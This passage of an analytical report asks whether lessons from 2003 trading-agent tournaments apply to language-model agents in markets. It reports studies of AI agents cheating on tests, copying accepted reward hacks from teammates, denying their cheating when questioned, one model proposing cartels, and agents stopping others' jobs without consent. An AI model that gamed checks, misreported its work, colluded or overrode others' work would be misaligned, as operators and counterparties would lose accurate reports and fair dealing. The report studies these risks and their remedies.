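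Other tests give less reassuring results, so a low rate of misbehaviour on one set of tasks is a poor guide to the rate on another. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some hacking exercises, and that more capable models cheated neither more nor less overall. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a forerunner of the model at the top of the table, took unsanctioned actions in its simulations more often than older OpenAI models did.

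Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about how AI agents behave outside tests. A language model classed 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks went well.

None of these figures measures how often agents exploit loopholes in a market. AISI counts actions that are out of scope or against the rules, whereas the early buyers of 2003 only accepted prices that suppliers offered to everyone. A model trained to be honest could have ordered 8,000 half-price parts without lying, so cheating rates could understate how often agents will exploit loopholes that the rules allow. They could also overstate it, since an agent that tampers with a test may still miss an opportunity in a price formula.

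An experiment with simulated servers suggests that models can fail to use a resource that has become available again. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents send jobs to either of two servers before a deadline. One server had failed and recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable. In one version, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, run with little or no extended reasoning, never tried the recovered server in 1,152 decisions. The researchers then added 69 words explaining that the server could come back. With a detailed status report, Haiku then tried it 99.3% of the time and Luna 58.3%, but with a shorter report both still almost never did.

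The person who writes the prompt may matter more than the model. People found loopholes in the tournaments by reading the rules, and a firm that deploys an agent can do the same and write what it finds into the agent's instructions. A model's honesty prevents this only if the model refuses to go along, as GPT-5.5 did when Fable 5 proposed cartels. One willing firm may be enough to start such behaviour, since the rush of 2003 began with a single agent, TacTex.

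### How strategies spread

In 2003, strategies spread when people read the game logs, worked out why a rival was winning and rewrote their own agents. Even so, within weeks most of the competing agents were buying heavily on day 0.

If thousands of language model agents run on one model and see the same information, they can all arrive at the same strategy independently, so the strategy may not need to spread between them. People can also copy a successful prompt in seconds without understanding why it works. Retraining is slower, but if a developer trained its next model on records of profitable deals, every customer who upgraded would get the resulting behaviour.

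Developers can make many agents more restrained in the same way. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. In 2003, by contrast, the Michigan team could restrain its own agent but could not change anyone else's.

Agents can also copy one another directly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier code and see whether the system had accepted it.

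When the record included a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

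Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. This may not be true of Claude models in general, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

The habit of cheating did not always last either. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, and in the networks no agent cheated on the second problem.

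These teams are very different from a market. Vaid's agents were colleagues with a shared record, and the cheat was the only way to pass the test. Rival traders have an additional reason to copy a strategy if it makes money, but they may not be able to see it. In the Supply Chain Management League, for example, agents negotiate in private. Strategies could still spread there through a shared model or through people who talk to one another.

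### Whether operators react in time

The supply chain game's organisers left the pricing formula in place throughout the summer of 2003, and their fix for 2004 did not stop the rush. This is weak evidence about commercial markets, because a tournament needs stable rules for its results to be meaningful, while the operator of a real marketplace can suspend an account, cancel a deal or halt trading the same day.

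The operator has to notice the problem first. AISI found that models often failed to admit cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI can still catch much of the cheating with an automated monitor and manual checks, but expects detection to become harder as models improve. In a market, an operator would do better to examine the deals than to question the agents. But early buying in 2003 would have looked like ordinary orders until the losses appeared.

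Blocking one agent's cheating may not stop other agents from cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in a team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and two did after a second. But after a single warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the system had already accepted the earlier cheat, compared with 20% if the system had not labelled it.

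A small change to a platform can also help quickly. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that placed group orders for several people, often before reading the others' messages. When the researchers reran failed orders with Claude Opus 5 without changing the platform, 45.5% met the request at issue. This rose to 73.1% when they added a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages.

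The researchers had identified that fault before choosing the remedy. In Diagon, by contrast, reasonable-sounding measures made things worse. Revealing each agent's model family split the market, and replacing three agents every three rounds instead of one every six worsened every tested outcome. An operator that acts within hours can still pick the wrong rule, as the organisers did with the storage charge. None of these experiments had an operator trying to stop a profitable strategy as it spread, so they cannot show whether one could do so in time.

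### What scale adds

Adding copies of the same agent to a market is more worrying than adding agents that reason differently. ATTac's designers expected eight copies of their agent to ruin one another. In Diagon, agents from the same model family made measurably more similar proposals than agents from different families.

The server experiment shows how such similarity can reduce the number of jobs agents complete. In its final round, nine agents each have one job left. The recovered server can take six jobs and the other server two, so the agents could complete eight. After seeing proof that the recovered server worked, four of the five models sent it nearly every job. Six jobs succeeded, three failed and the other server went unused. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to the smaller server.

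This crowding was not an equilibrium, because if the other eight agents all choose the larger server, the ninth has a two in three chance of success there but is certain to succeed at the smaller one. The agents were not told how many others remained, but the crowding continued when Ezaki and colleagues gave two of the models this number.

Putting a random number between 0 and 1 in each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for, worked better for some models. The table shows how many of the eight possible jobs each group of nine agents completed on average.

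| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

GPT-6.1 Sol tended to choose the smaller server when it was given a high number. Giving the agents different numbers therefore spread them out, while giving them all the same number sometimes sent most of them to the smaller server. A marketplace could easily try giving each agent a different number. Crowding did no harm when only six jobs remained or when the agents had another round to try again. Adding agents makes the outcome worse only when together they want more of the popular option than is available, as the hotel bidders did in 2000.

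*Worse Together* tested agents that shared a resource but worked for different people. Its 77 scenarios involve a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. The researchers compared one coordinator serving everybody with separate agents that could message one another. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The clinic row gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing out.

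| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator met the request at issue about twice as often as the team. But stricter booking instructions raised the clinic teams of separate agents to 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5, ahead of the coordinators.

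Larger teams did worse with the computing budget. Paliskara and colleagues link their lower scores to agents that started late or never acted, and especially to spending on work that was never finished. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once, compared with 10% and 25% in teams of 16. The larger teams had different tasks, so size may not explain the whole drop. Some agents also interfered with others' work. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank others' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. The group often did better when this happened, as with Deep Maize's preemption.

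These agents shared resources rather than trading, and they paid nothing to use the budget. A market price would have risen with demand and driven some of them away. Although prices failed to prevent the rush of 2003, traders would probably do less badly than the agents in this experiment.

Having more agents can even help. Collusion becomes harder with more sellers, and TacTex and cwiBroker earned far less in Power TAC games with more brokers. Vaid found that when teams started with an empty record, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of seven, and only two of 159 cheated in teams of 256. Diagon always had 25 agents, so it cannot show what happens as a market grows. In Magentic Marketplace, customers' agents chose worse when they saw more sellers, but that result concerns the amount of information rather than the number of traders.

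### How much agents trade now

*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that agents placed about one order in 6,150 on Black Friday 2026. People mostly used AI to choose products, then made the purchases themselves. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle the transaction.

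The number of orders placed by agents is growing fast. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), based on the company's network of online shops, reports that agents' orders in late November were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. If agents' share of orders, one in 6,150, grew as much again, it would reach about 3%. But the two figures may cover different shops, and growth from such a low base rarely continues at that rate. The average agent's order was worth $218, compared with $98 for people buying directly.

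The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse placed 53% of agents' orders in Forter's data. If those orders came from similar models with similar instructions, a shared mistake could affect half of this small market at once.

Almost none of this is trade between agents of the kind seen in the tournaments. A shopping agent fills a basket and pays the shop's price, so it has nobody to bargain with. Many such agents could still buy all of a shop's stock of a mispriced product, much as the supply chain agents did with half-price parts. Public data on deals with an agent on both sides is hard to find. Project Deal produced real sales, but only 186, all between coworkers. Liu and colleagues describe agent-only platforms that are still adding basic features such as escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer has the goods.

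The rules are just as unfinished. About 20% of agents' orders in Forter's data used a commerce protocol, a standard way for an agent to send an order and payment to a shop. The rest presumably went through checkouts designed for people. The article *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* asks whether a short interview gives an agent authority to make every later deal, and whether the firm that deployed the agent, the company that made the model or the person who wrote the prompt should pay for a bad one. Contract and competition law already bind the people and firms behind the agents, although it is unsettled how courts will apply it. Anthropic therefore goes too far in saying that legal frameworks for such deals "simply don't exist yet".

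Law and contracts would have made some tournament tactics much riskier. A computer maker that asked a real supplier to reserve 85,000 parts might have to pay a deposit, and rivals could sue if the request was meant only to block them. Reputation is a weaker safeguard. Deep Maize accepted a reputation penalty because the penalty came too late to matter, and Diagon's agents kept disputing deals even though both sides' records were visible. None of these safeguards would stop a firm from buying too much at a price the seller freely offered.

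### Verdicts on the five premises

Incentives largely caused the rush for parts and the bidding wars, and early results suggest that rules matter just as much to language model agents. But incentives do not determine which agent first finds an opportunity or exactly how much the agents lose.

Deployers will very probably find loopholes, because they have the motive and need only one success. How often models will do so without being told to is uncertain, and their cheating rates, which range from 0.8% to 62.8%, vary too much for a single forecast to cover all of them.

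Profitable strategies will probably spread wherever agents share a model or can see what earns money for others, and they could spread faster than they did among the teams of 2003. The best evidence of direct copying comes from teams of programmers, so it still needs to be tested among competing traders.

The tournaments do not establish that operators will be too slow to repair the rules, because tournament organisers had reasons to leave the rules alone that a commercial operator lacks. Choosing a repair that works may be harder than acting quickly.

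Adding more agents will make outcomes worse when the agents are alike, they want the same scarce thing, and neither prices nor chance spreads them out. It probably won't worsen collusion, since each additional seller might undercut the rest.
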